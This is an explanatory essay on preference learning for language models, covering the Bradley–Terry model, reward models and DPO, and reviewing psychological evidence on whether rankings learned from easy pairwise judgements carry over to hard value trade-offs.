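# Generalising value rankings from easy pairwise judgements to hard trade-offs

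## Pairwise comparisons, preference models and what makes a case hard

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. People repeatedly pick the better of two options, and a statistical procedure uses their picks to score every option and rank them. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a version of this idea in 1927, and chess federations and designers of recommendation systems have used later versions. AI companies now use preference learning to shape the behaviour of language models. People compare two answers to the same question, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they pick.

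Some of these choices are easy. Nearly everyone prefers a correct, polite answer to a rude, wrong one. People waver when they must choose between two good things, such as an honest answer that will hurt and a gentle one that leaves something out. If people judge well in the easy cases and badly in the hard ones, perhaps a machine could learn what they value from the easy cases and use that to decide the hard ones. Whether it could is partly a statistical question and partly an ethical one, and both depend on how the scores are produced.

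### Why developers collect comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down "helpful" or "honest" as a formula that a computer could maximise. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats people's choices as a stand-in for the missing formula. Developers ask for choices rather than grades because people are bad at grading. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Raters also use the scale differently, so one may give a 7 where another would give an 8. And a rater can pick the better of two answers without being able to write a good one.

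Each record in a typical dataset has three parts: a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The rater judged the chosen answer only to be better than the other, so both may be wrong or both fine. Raters often give more detail. Anthropic's early annotators, for instance, used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert reports that the usual practice is to discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only its direction. The result is a pairwise comparison in the strict sense, a judgement that one of two options is better, but not by how much.

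### From comparisons to scores

A preference model is a model fitted to comparisons that gives each option a score and predicts which of two options people will prefer. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of options A and B, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the margin. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22 and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, the model predicts that people will pick A about 82% of the time. The odds of picking A are then roughly 4.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5, because the margin in this model is the log-odds of the choice. A margin of zero gives an even split, and a margin of 4 gives about 98% for A.

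Predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhao concludes that the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt, so a high score doesn't show that an answer is good, only that it should beat lower-scoring answers to the same prompt.

To fit the model, a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Every comparison carries a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually picked. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. The computer then nudges the scores to bring the total penalty down, and repeats. For any one pair, the size of the nudge to the margin is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected option: 0.18 at a margin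 of 1.5, but only 0.02 at a margin of 4. So once the model predicts a choice with confidence, further examples of that choice teach it very little. (This will matter for a dataset made up of nothing but obvious choices.)

A chess federation can keep a separate number for each player, but the possible answers to possible questions are endless, so developers need a function that can score text nobody has compared. They take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, and train the combined model on comparisons using the penalty just described. When its scores are used to train another model, the scorer is called a reward model. The second model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a further penalty for drifting too far from where the second model started.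 Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the language model directly, without a separate scorer.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the name "reward model" because it describes the model's function as a target for optimisation without suggesting an accurate picture of human values. This caution is justified because real data often violate the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number can sum up an option, that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two such numbers, and that comparisons are independent and unaffected by who does the judging.

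Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that in that case the fitting procedure finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If the real frequencies follow the formula and there is enough data, the procedure recovers them exactly. But this guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs in the data. If a dataset leaves out the hard pairs, predictions about them need further justification.

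### Three ways for a choice to be hard

"Hard" covers at least three different situations, and arguments about learning from easy cases go wrong when they slide between them.

A comparison may be hard because the margin between the options is small. Someone choosing between two photographs taken a second apart may hesitate, but the choice matters little because the two are about equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) shows one way to look for such pairs. It trains ten reward models on the same comparisons, shuffled into a different order each time, and averages the ten score differences for each pair. An average near zero indicates a pair that the models can barely separate, although a mistaken label can also affect these averages.

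A case can also be hard because values conflict. Suppose a mother is offered a better-paid job that would take away most of her evenings with her children. The options are very different, each is clearly better in one respect, and the difficulty is in weighing the pay against the time with her children. Zhao gives a medical example in which one answer to a patient's question is cautious and admits uncertainty, while the other is shorter but omits a critical caveat. Raters choose the cautious one. We can't infer from their choice how much they valued caution or brevity, so we can't predict from it what they would choose if the caveat were minor and the cautious answer ran to three pages.

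Finally, people may disagree even when each of them is certain. For example, half an office may want the heating at 19 degrees and the other half may want 23. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgements made under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. Sometimes they are answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

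A preference model fitted to everybody's choices at once can give these situations the same fitted margin, which makes them hard to tell apart. The margin is zero when the office splits evenly over the heating, when nobody can choose between two photographs, and when every person is torn over a conflict of values and answers one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday.

A pair can also be hard in the sense that its values conflict, yet easy to judge. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find an injured stranger who needs a lift to hospital. Keeping the promise and helping the stranger are both worth something, but almost nobody hesitates or disagrees about which to do. From here on, an easy comparison means a pair like this one, on which nearly everyone, asked repeatedly, gives the same answer. A "hard trade-off" means a pair, like the job offer but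 unlike the photographs, in which each option is better on some value and people hesitate, waver or disagree.

Easy comparisons can teach us about trade-offs only because some of them involve a conflict between values. If one option in every easy pair were better in all respects, the data would confirm that people like honesty and kindness but not show how much of one they would give up for the other. The lunch example, which does involve a conflict, shows that a stranger's injury outweighs a lunch promise. It doesn't show by how much, or whether this would still hold if the injury were a sprained wrist and the promise were to attend a wedding.

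### Learning from the obvious cases

The proposal is to collect only the judgements people find obvious, fit a ranking of values to them, and apply that ranking to cases where people hesitate.

Dataset builders already do something like the first part of the proposal. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers often remove or down-weight items on which annotators disagree a lot. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants can tell when a user's remembered preferences are appropriate to the task, kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. It excluded cases such as an unusual formatting style in a formal message, which some readers would find clearer and others improper. This is reasonable for a test, since a disputed answer key makes the results hard to interpret. The proposal is bolder because it relies on the model to judge the kind of case that the data left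 out.

The main attraction of learning from easy comparisons is clean labels. Ghafouri and colleagues think that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences, whereas on value-laden questions people often form an opinion on the spot, or answer without having one. A dataset of obvious judgements would contain few such answers. Developers would also not have to take sides in disputes at the labelling stage. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar strategy for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human judges, which is to reduce hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. Its methods make that reduction through debates between models or AI assistants for the judges, whereas learning from easy comparisons would have to rely on statistics.

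A small calculation shows how easy comparisons might settle a harder one. Suppose people prefer a good answer, A, to a bad one, C, 99.3% of the time, and prefer another good answer, B, to C 98.2% of the time, but nobody has compared A with B. In the Bradley–Terry model, those frequencies correspond to margins of about 5 and 4. A therefore leads B by a margin of 1, and the model predicts that people would pick A over B about 73% of the time. However, this prediction depends on a difference of about one percentage point between two near-unanimous results, so a few careless clicks could reverse it.

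Thermometers get their scale in a similar way. The maker marks the level of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water, two points that nobody disputes, and divides the tube between the marks into equal parts. This works because mercury expands almost evenly over that range, a fact that someone had to discover. The proposal relies on comparable facts about people, their values and the models that learn from them.

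Generalising from easy comparisons to hard trade-offs raises several questions. Are obvious judgements as reliable as they look, and are hard ones much less reliable? Does an obvious choice carry any usable information about how much better the winner is, which the subtraction above requires? Could two scoring functions agree on every easy pair but rank the hard cases differently? Does a value keep its weight from one case to the next, so that honesty counts as much at a deathbed as in a job reference? Does a hard case have a correct ranking at all? If it doesn't, a confident score for it is made up. Can anyone find comparisons that are easy to answer but still informative? Zhao warns that a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad may teach a model coarse habits of format and refusal and little about subtle truthfulness. The remaining questions need experiments: how well language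 models learn from easy pairs alone, and whether the resulting models carry easy judgements over to hard cases.

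## How reliable people's answers are in obvious and in hard comparisons

The case for learning from obvious choices assumes that people answer easy questions reliably and hard ones badly. Checking this requires asking the same people the same questions more than once, which surveys of moral opinion rarely do. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did so in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant, and participants chose which one should get the only available kidney.

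### Asking the same question again

Study One had 30 participants and described each patient by four features: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past drinking and past serious crimes. Study Two had 82 participants and used five other features, listed below. Every session contained 60 questions. Most showed a random pair of patients, but six pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in Study Two). The researchers sometimes swapped the patients left to right and reordered the features to make these pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of the six to be uncontroversial and three to be controversial. The results cover only the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

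Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to the same comparison. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable. The table gives the results for Study Two, which had more participants and less stable answers. It lists each patient's features in this order: years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight.

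| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontroversial 1 | 20, 2, 5, 30, normal | 5, 0, 3, 40, overweight | 99.2% (A) | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 20, 1, 5, 30, overweight | 10, 0, 5, 0, morbidly obese | 99.7% (A) | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 10, 0, 1, 20, morbidly obese | 10, 0, 7, 30, normal | 99.5% (B) | 99.4% |
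| Controversial 1 | 25, 2, 5, 10, normal | 20, 1, 7, 30, overweight | 63.2% (A) | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 10, 1, 5, 20, underweight | 20, 0, 3, 40, obese | 52.9% (A) | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 5, 0, 7, 20, normal | 10, 2, 3, 30, obese | 71.9% (A) | 87.9% |

People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs and 86–88% of the time on the controversial ones. The gap is wider than it looks, because this measure of stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered the same question twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Someone who is 86% stable will give different answers on two separate occasions about 24% of the time, compared with about 2% for someone who is 99% stable, and a survey that asks each question only once can't detect these changes.

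In two of the three uncontroversial pairs, however, one patient is at least as well placed on every feature, assuming that dependants and a long wait count in a patient's favour and obesity counts against. Only the first pair contains any conflict, and it is slight. Patient B could work ten more hours a week, but Patient A would gain fifteen more years of life and is ahead on everything else. The 99.0% for that pair is encouraging, but it is only one pair. Most of the evidence that easy answers are repeatable therefore comes from pairs with nothing to trade off, which can't show how much one value counts against another.

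On the second controversial pair the answers split almost evenly, at 53 to 47. If every participant had had no preference, average stability would have been near the 59% expected from coin tossing. It was 86%, so most participants preferred one option and usually chose it. Much of the pair's apparent difficulty in the pooled data therefore comes from disagreement between people. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers at once would give the pair a margin of about 0.1, whereas a person who is 86% stable has a margin of about 1.8 in one direction or the other. Participants' stability on controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six.

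Slips of the mouse are unlikely to explain why people wavered, because participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They don't seem to have rushed either. On controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. For the second pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) also found slower answers to close calls about self-driving cars. The number of things to consider doesn't explain the wavering either, since the patients differ on all five features in the first uncontroversial pair as well as in the controversial pairs.

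The best predictor of a stable answer was how closely the participant valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave a weight for each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. The larger the gap between two patients' scores, the more stable the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial pairs. The researchers counted a question as difficult when this gap was small. They inferred difficulty from choices and did not ask people how hard they found each question. The method itself may produce part of the correlation, because the repeated pairs supplied twelve of the 60 questions in each session, and someone who wavers on a pair pulls the two patients' scores together.

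Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether a person's whole pattern of choices, beyond the six repeated pairs, holds from one day to the next. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average. Models trained on so few answers will differ a little even if the person never changes, so the researchers also simulated a chooser who always applied the same rules in the same order, starting with the longest wait. Predictions matched for 88.6% of pairs when both models were of that chooser, and for 73.4% when the models were of two different people.

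In these figures, people agree with themselves on another day only slightly more than they agree with a stranger, but the real difference is probably larger. The models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, and the extra data should have made them less noisy and raised their agreement. The simulated chooser never made a mistake, so even a real person with fixed values would fall short of 88.6% through occasional lapses. The nine-point shortfall is partly noise and perhaps partly a change of mind. The proportions matter for data collection because asking more questions in one sitting averages out random lapses but can't reveal whether the person would have weighed things differently the following week.

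The participants were mostly Americans answering for pay, with no stake in who got the kidney, and doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But those who dropped out may have been the less careful ones, in which case the figures overstate how consistent people in general are. Earlier work on trolley-style dilemmas, in which some people must die to save others, points to similar inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues report that between 8% and 20% of participants changed their answers.

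### Asking the same question differently

The kidney studies varied only the layout of a question. When two values conflict, changing the kind of answer people have to give can shift their judgements much more, and in a predictable direction.

In a 1988 paper, *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, the psychologists Amos Tversky, Samuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described a problem in which about 600 people die on the roads each year and a ministry is considering two safety programmes. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 and cost $55 million a year. Programme Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people simply had to choose, about two thirds picked X. They were willing to spend an extra $43 million to save 70 more lives, or about $600,000 per life.

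Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same two programmes with X's cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Anyone who prefers X at $55 million should write a higher figure, because only a higher cost would make X no better than Y. More than nine in ten wrote a lower one. They had therefore valued a life at less than $600,000, while most of the participants who chose between the programmes had valued it at more.

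Psychologists call this the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, which here is lives. When they match, they give the other attribute more weight. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because people rely more on the prominent attribute when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal. A pairwise comparison requires people to tell options apart, so a dataset of such comparisons should favour whichever value people consider most important.

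Asking raters how strongly they prefer the option they chose would not remove the tilt towards the prominent attribute. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured that attribute when judging strength of preference, just as they did when choosing, while their ratings fell between choice and matching.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. Tversky and his co-authors thought that people give an attribute different weights in different tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments on gambles and got results that did not fit that theory. They argued that people combine information differently when they rate a gamble than when they put a price on it. But their participants still ranked the gambles in a different order depending on how they were asked.

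Choosers and matchers would agree on a pair in which one option is better on every attribute, for example if Programme X saved more lives and also cost less. Easy pairs in which the values conflict are less reliable, since the choice may seem obvious precisely because people attend to the prominent value and hardly consider the other. A model fitted to those choices would learn to favour lives over money, and would apply a high price per life in cases where the same people, if they had to name a price, would name a lower one.

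Matching has its own problems, because people asked to put a number on something often don't have one in mind. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a trackball. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball. The students with the highest digits even offered more for the trackball ($26) than those with the lowest offered for the keyboard, so a researcher who compared prices across students could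 get the ranking backwards.

Because the students may not have known the products well enough, Ariely and colleagues next used unpleasant noises, which participants could sample before pricing them. They played 132 people a 30-second screech and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for screeches of various lengths. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group about 40. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, but the gap between them did not narrow over nine rounds.

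In another experiment, with payments and noises ten times as large, the starting figure again came from social security numbers and again affected the price. But it made no detectable difference when participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk has gone off.

This is good news for pairwise comparisons, because an arbitrary number that can more than triple a price seems not to change people's rankings. Similarly, when Mellers and colleagues changed the mix of gambles on offer, the spacing between people's judgements shifted but the order hardly changed.

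Ariely and colleagues think that people's answers can be consistent because the first one becomes a precedent for the rest. Suppose someone has no firm idea what wine is worth and happens to agree to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle. They will then obviously agree to pay $25 for a rare one, and their later answers will be orderly too. Their answers would have been just as orderly if the first had been different. In one test, 44 students heard three noises, each with a suggested price, and the prices either rose from 10 to 90 cents or fell from 90 to 10. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three prices, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

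### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to make certain trade-offs at all. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would not give up for any amount of anything else. They suggested that these values express rules about what one may do, whatever the consequences. If so, people who hold such values should care little about quantities, feel that the rules bind them personally, get angry when someone proposes a trade and persuade themselves that no trade is necessary. In five studies, each of these tendencies was associated with refusing to trade.

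A refusal looks like an ideal easy judgement, because the person doesn't hesitate and the wording of the question may not matter much. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin gave people environmental problems and described the outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording swayed participants with few protected values but not those with strong ones.

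Problems arise when someone tries to turn a refusal to trade away a value into a weight. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that if no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, the rate of exchange between them is infinite. In a preference model, the protected value should then win every comparison by an unlimited margin, however small the harm to it and however large the benefit on the other side.

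When people say an action could never be acceptable, they don't seem to mean it. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students whether each of thirteen actions could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% of the answers were "never". The figure was 90% for a company dumping its rubbish in a river and 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins. The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would justify the actions they had ruled out, and they could do so for about half of them. They withdrew only about one "never" in ten, however, so the commitments were not empty. In later experiments, people claimed absolute values less often when the harm was small or unlikely. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they would any other, though they tended to believe that such conflicts don't happen in real life.

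Baron and Leshner's explanation is that someone who says "never" is imagining a typical violation, of a certain size and likelihood, and hasn't looked for exceptions. They cite an American survey in which 89% of people supported free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29% would let Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan put their case on public television. As they point out, the two answers needn't conflict, because a right to speak may not include a right to a television slot. Still, nobody could have predicted the 29% from the 89%. An absolute judgement may be a reliable guide to the typical case the person imagined, but hard trade-offs are often untypical.

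People sometimes refuse to make a trade-off because of the units it is stated in. *What's bad is easy* describes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people typically treated a trade-off as taboo when they had to put a dollar value on something like freedom. The same people might be willing to say how much freedom they would give up for safety.

### Evidence that people trade values off consistently

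The results so far make people look muddled whenever values conflict. Ricardo Guzmán, María Teresa Barbato, Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides reached a more favourable conclusion in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent and strike a balance between conflicting moral values* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). They asked people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing would kill civilians but save soldiers by ending the war sooner. Participants could choose any amount of bombing, from none to enough to end the war at once, and the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed changed from problem to problem.

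The researchers checked the answers against a condition from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person chooses outcome M in one problem when outcome N was also available. This implies that they consider M at least as good as N. Suppose they then choose N in another problem, although they could have had an outcome with as few civilian deaths as M and fewer dead soldiers. This implies that they consider N at least as good as something better than M, which contradicts the first choice. The axiom rules out such contradictions, including those that emerge only through a chain of choices. If a person's answers satisfy the axiom, a single ranking of the outcomes could have produced them all.

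Many participants chose compromises and shifted them when the sacrifice required to save soldiers changed, and their judgements largely respected the axiom. Poliquin's *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* reports a similar 1988 finding by Beattie that people often judged consistently even when they found a comparison difficult.

This is compatible with arbitrary prices and reversals between choosing and matching, partly because the axiom tests only whether one set of answers fits some ranking. It doesn't test whether the person would show the same ranking a week later, after a different opening question or in a different kind of task. Ariely and colleagues had already pointed out that shoppers who remember their earlier choices and try to stay in line with them will look consistent, even if the first choice was an accident. The theory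 that Guzmán and his co-authors propose also allows for this, because in their account the mind builds a temporary ranking for the situation at hand.

The kidney studies are consistent with these findings. In Study Two, each participant's choices were orderly enough for a model to predict them with 89% accuracy on average, but models of the same person from different sessions still made different predictions for about a fifth of all possible pairs.

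The tasks also differ in ways that would make people more consistent about the war. Each war problem trades only civilians' lives against soldiers' lives, at a rate participants can see. The controversial kidney pairs involve five features at once, and participants aren't told how many years on a waiting list equal one elderly dependant. Some participants will also pass the consistency test without weighing anything, since a person who refuses to bomb civilians in every problem never contradicts themselves. Only the people who compromise show that intuition can weigh civilians' lives against soldiers' lives consistently.

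Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same people the war problems twice, some weeks apart, with a different opening problem each time. If people have stable weights, the rate at which they trade civilians for soldiers should stay roughly the same. If they are following a precedent set by their first answer, their answers should be consistent within each sitting, but the rate should change between sittings. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that people can apply a trade-off consistently within one sitting. A dataset collected in one sitting can therefore pass every consistency test and still record weights that the same people would not use a month later.

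### When a repeatable answer is wrong

In psychology, a measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The 99% figure for obvious kidney pairs is about reliability, so those easy judgements could still be mistaken.

People may agree because they have all been influenced by the same thing, so agreement alone doesn't show that their answers are accurate. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to a screeching noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others a payment of a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups converged on different figures. Students in the groups that had started from a dollar earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in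 the other groups. Someone who saw only one group would have mistaken its growing agreement for a sign of accuracy. Annotators who have all studied the same worked example in their instructions could likewise agree because of that example.

Shared influence may even affect whether people judge something to be good or bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay to whitewash a fence. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that, at least in some situations, people don't reliably know whether they find a familiar activity pleasant.

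Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, also argues that people valuing a public good often judge how important that kind of good is and ignore how much of it is at stake. Baron and Greene (1996) ran eleven experiments on this in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*. The results did not support the idea that people were simply enjoying the warm glow of giving, and fitted better with the idea that people notice the type of good more than its quantity.

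Suppose nearly everyone prefers saving a forest to building a car park, and says so equally firmly whether the forest covers ten hectares or ten thousand. Both answers may be right. But if people would say the same about three trees, they are responding to the word "forest", and a model trained on these pairs will learn a weight for that word.

Comparing options side by side can help people judge quantities that are hard to evaluate alone. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately preferred the first, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. Comparison helps in this way only when the quantity differs between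 the two options.

Pairwise comparison isn't neutral between moral views. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both choices side by side, it depended on the total amount of harm, and not on whether the harm was done or allowed. A utilitarian will think that the side-by-side format removed a confusion, while someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will think that it made people overlook the most important fact. Pairwise comparison favours the utilitarian here, and repeating the question wouldn't change that.

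Finally, people may be responding to something that merely accompanies what they care about. Baron reports that judgements of value depend on irrelevant features, such as what a good costs to provide, or whether people or nature caused its decline. Raters of chatbot answers can make a similar mistake. For example, raters without medical training might all prefer a clear, confident answer about drug doses to a rambling one, and prefer it again a week later. If the clear answer contains the wrong dose, adding a thousand similar raters would only make the error look better supported. A pharmacist could find the error by checking the dose. A researcher could test what the raters were responding to by putting the right dose in the clear answer and the wrong one in the rambling answer, then seeing whether anyone's choice changed.

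## What an obvious comparison says about strength of preference

Even a correct and repeatable judgement may not show how strong a preference is, which we need to know to resolve a trade-off. Knowing that people prefer true answers to false ones, and kind answers to rude ones, doesn't tell us whether they would prefer a true but rude answer to a false but kind one. That depends on whether truth improves an answer more than kindness does.

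Economists call information ordinal if it covers only which option is better, and cardinal if it also covers how much better. The finishing order of a race is ordinal and the runners' times are cardinal. If Ann beats Beth in the first race and Beth beats Ann in the second, we need the times to work out who was faster overall. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives another use for cardinal information. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C, even though the person never compared them.

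A pairwise comparison is ordinal, so it records which option someone prefers but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strong the preference is from how often people choose each option. This works tolerably when people pick one option 60% or 80% of the time, but badly when nearly everyone picks the same one.

### Why near-unanimous answers hide the margin

In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice rate of 99% corresponds to a margin of 4.6, the natural logarithm of the 99-to-1 odds. A rate of 99.9% corresponds to a margin of 6.9, about 50% larger. But if a researcher asks 100 people, all of them will agree about 37% of the time at the 99% rate and about 90% of the time at the 99.9% rate, so a unanimous result does little to distinguish the two margins.

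Fisher information measures how much a single answer helps in estimating a quantity. For the margin, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more popular choice. A small increase in the margin raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so p barely changes when it is near 100%. The variance of a single answer is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the rate at which p changes with the margin, divided by this variance, which gives p(1 − p). The table shows how many answers a researcher would need to estimate the margin with a standard error of 0.2.

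| Choice rate | Margin | Information in one answer | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0010 | about 25,000 |

Developers rarely ask about the same pair thousands of times. They rely on a model that applies information from one pair to others, so that small amounts of information add up. Even so, about 25 answers to pairs with a 99% choice rate provide only as much information about margins as one answer to an evenly split pair. If respondents are unanimous on every pair, the data put no upper limit on the margins, and the fitting procedure must use some other rule to set them.

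Slips can also make large margins look smaller. If people press the wrong button once in a hundred times, the choice rate can't rise above 99%, so the margin will appear to be at most 4.6 even if the true margin is 10. In the second kidney study, the choice rates for the three uncontroversial pairs correspond to margins between 4.8 and 5.8, and a little inattention could produce that whole range.

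### A spelling mistake and a medical error

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that very high choice rates are a poor guide to what matters, even when a researcher has enough careful judgements to measure them precisely. They describe two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both the same margin, even though correcting the medical advice is far more important than correcting the spelling.

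A choice rate depends on both how much better one option is and how easily people can tell that it is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judgements are equally noisy in every pair, so it attributes any difference in choice rates to how much better one option is. A spelling mistake makes little difference to an answer, but nobody who notices it thinks it improves the answer. A developer who collects only obvious comparisons selects pairs in which the better option is easy to recognise, and will end up giving trivial and grave differences the same label.

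Whitfill and Slocum also prove a theorem about the limits of ordinal data. Suppose a developer wants to find their favourite of several language models, and the data consist of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. No training method can find that model from such data in every possible case, however many comparisons there are.

The proof needs only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and Model 2 writes the better birthday message. A hospital and a greetings card company agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but the hospital cares more about the dose and prefers Model 1 overall, while the card company prefers Model 2. Their prompt-by-prompt comparisons would produce identical datasets. A training method that works only from the dataset must choose the same model for both, so one of them will get the model it doesn't prefer.

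This result shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. It also depends on the kind of comparison in the data. If the hospital and the card company had compared the two models as wholes, a single ordinal judgement from each would have revealed the difference between the two organisations. The comparison between the lunch promise and the injured stranger is of this more useful kind, because one ordinal judgement shows which value outweighs the other.

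Training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts, even when no one has supplied information about them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during a DPO run. The average penalty fell, as it should, but the penalty on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it started. The run had improved the model on some prompts at the expense of others, although the data didn't show which prompts mattered more.

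### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tried to collect the missing information about strength of preference by asking people for it directly. They hired five annotators and showed them over 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The annotators picked the better answer and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum report that asking for an amount made the comparisons take only 6–10% longer.

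The amounts differed between pairs that a comparison would record in the same way. For a prompt about common data structures in computing, the better answer listed several and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. The annotator's amount was 6.34. For a prompt about what people mean by the "nuclear family", both answers were accurate, but the preferred one was more formal and informative, and the amount was 0.13.

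To use these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed the training target. Ordinary DPO pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Their version tries to make the difference in scores match the amount, so the difference for a pair worth 5 should be five times that for a pair worth 1. They trained one model each way and compared the score differences with the amounts for held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error.

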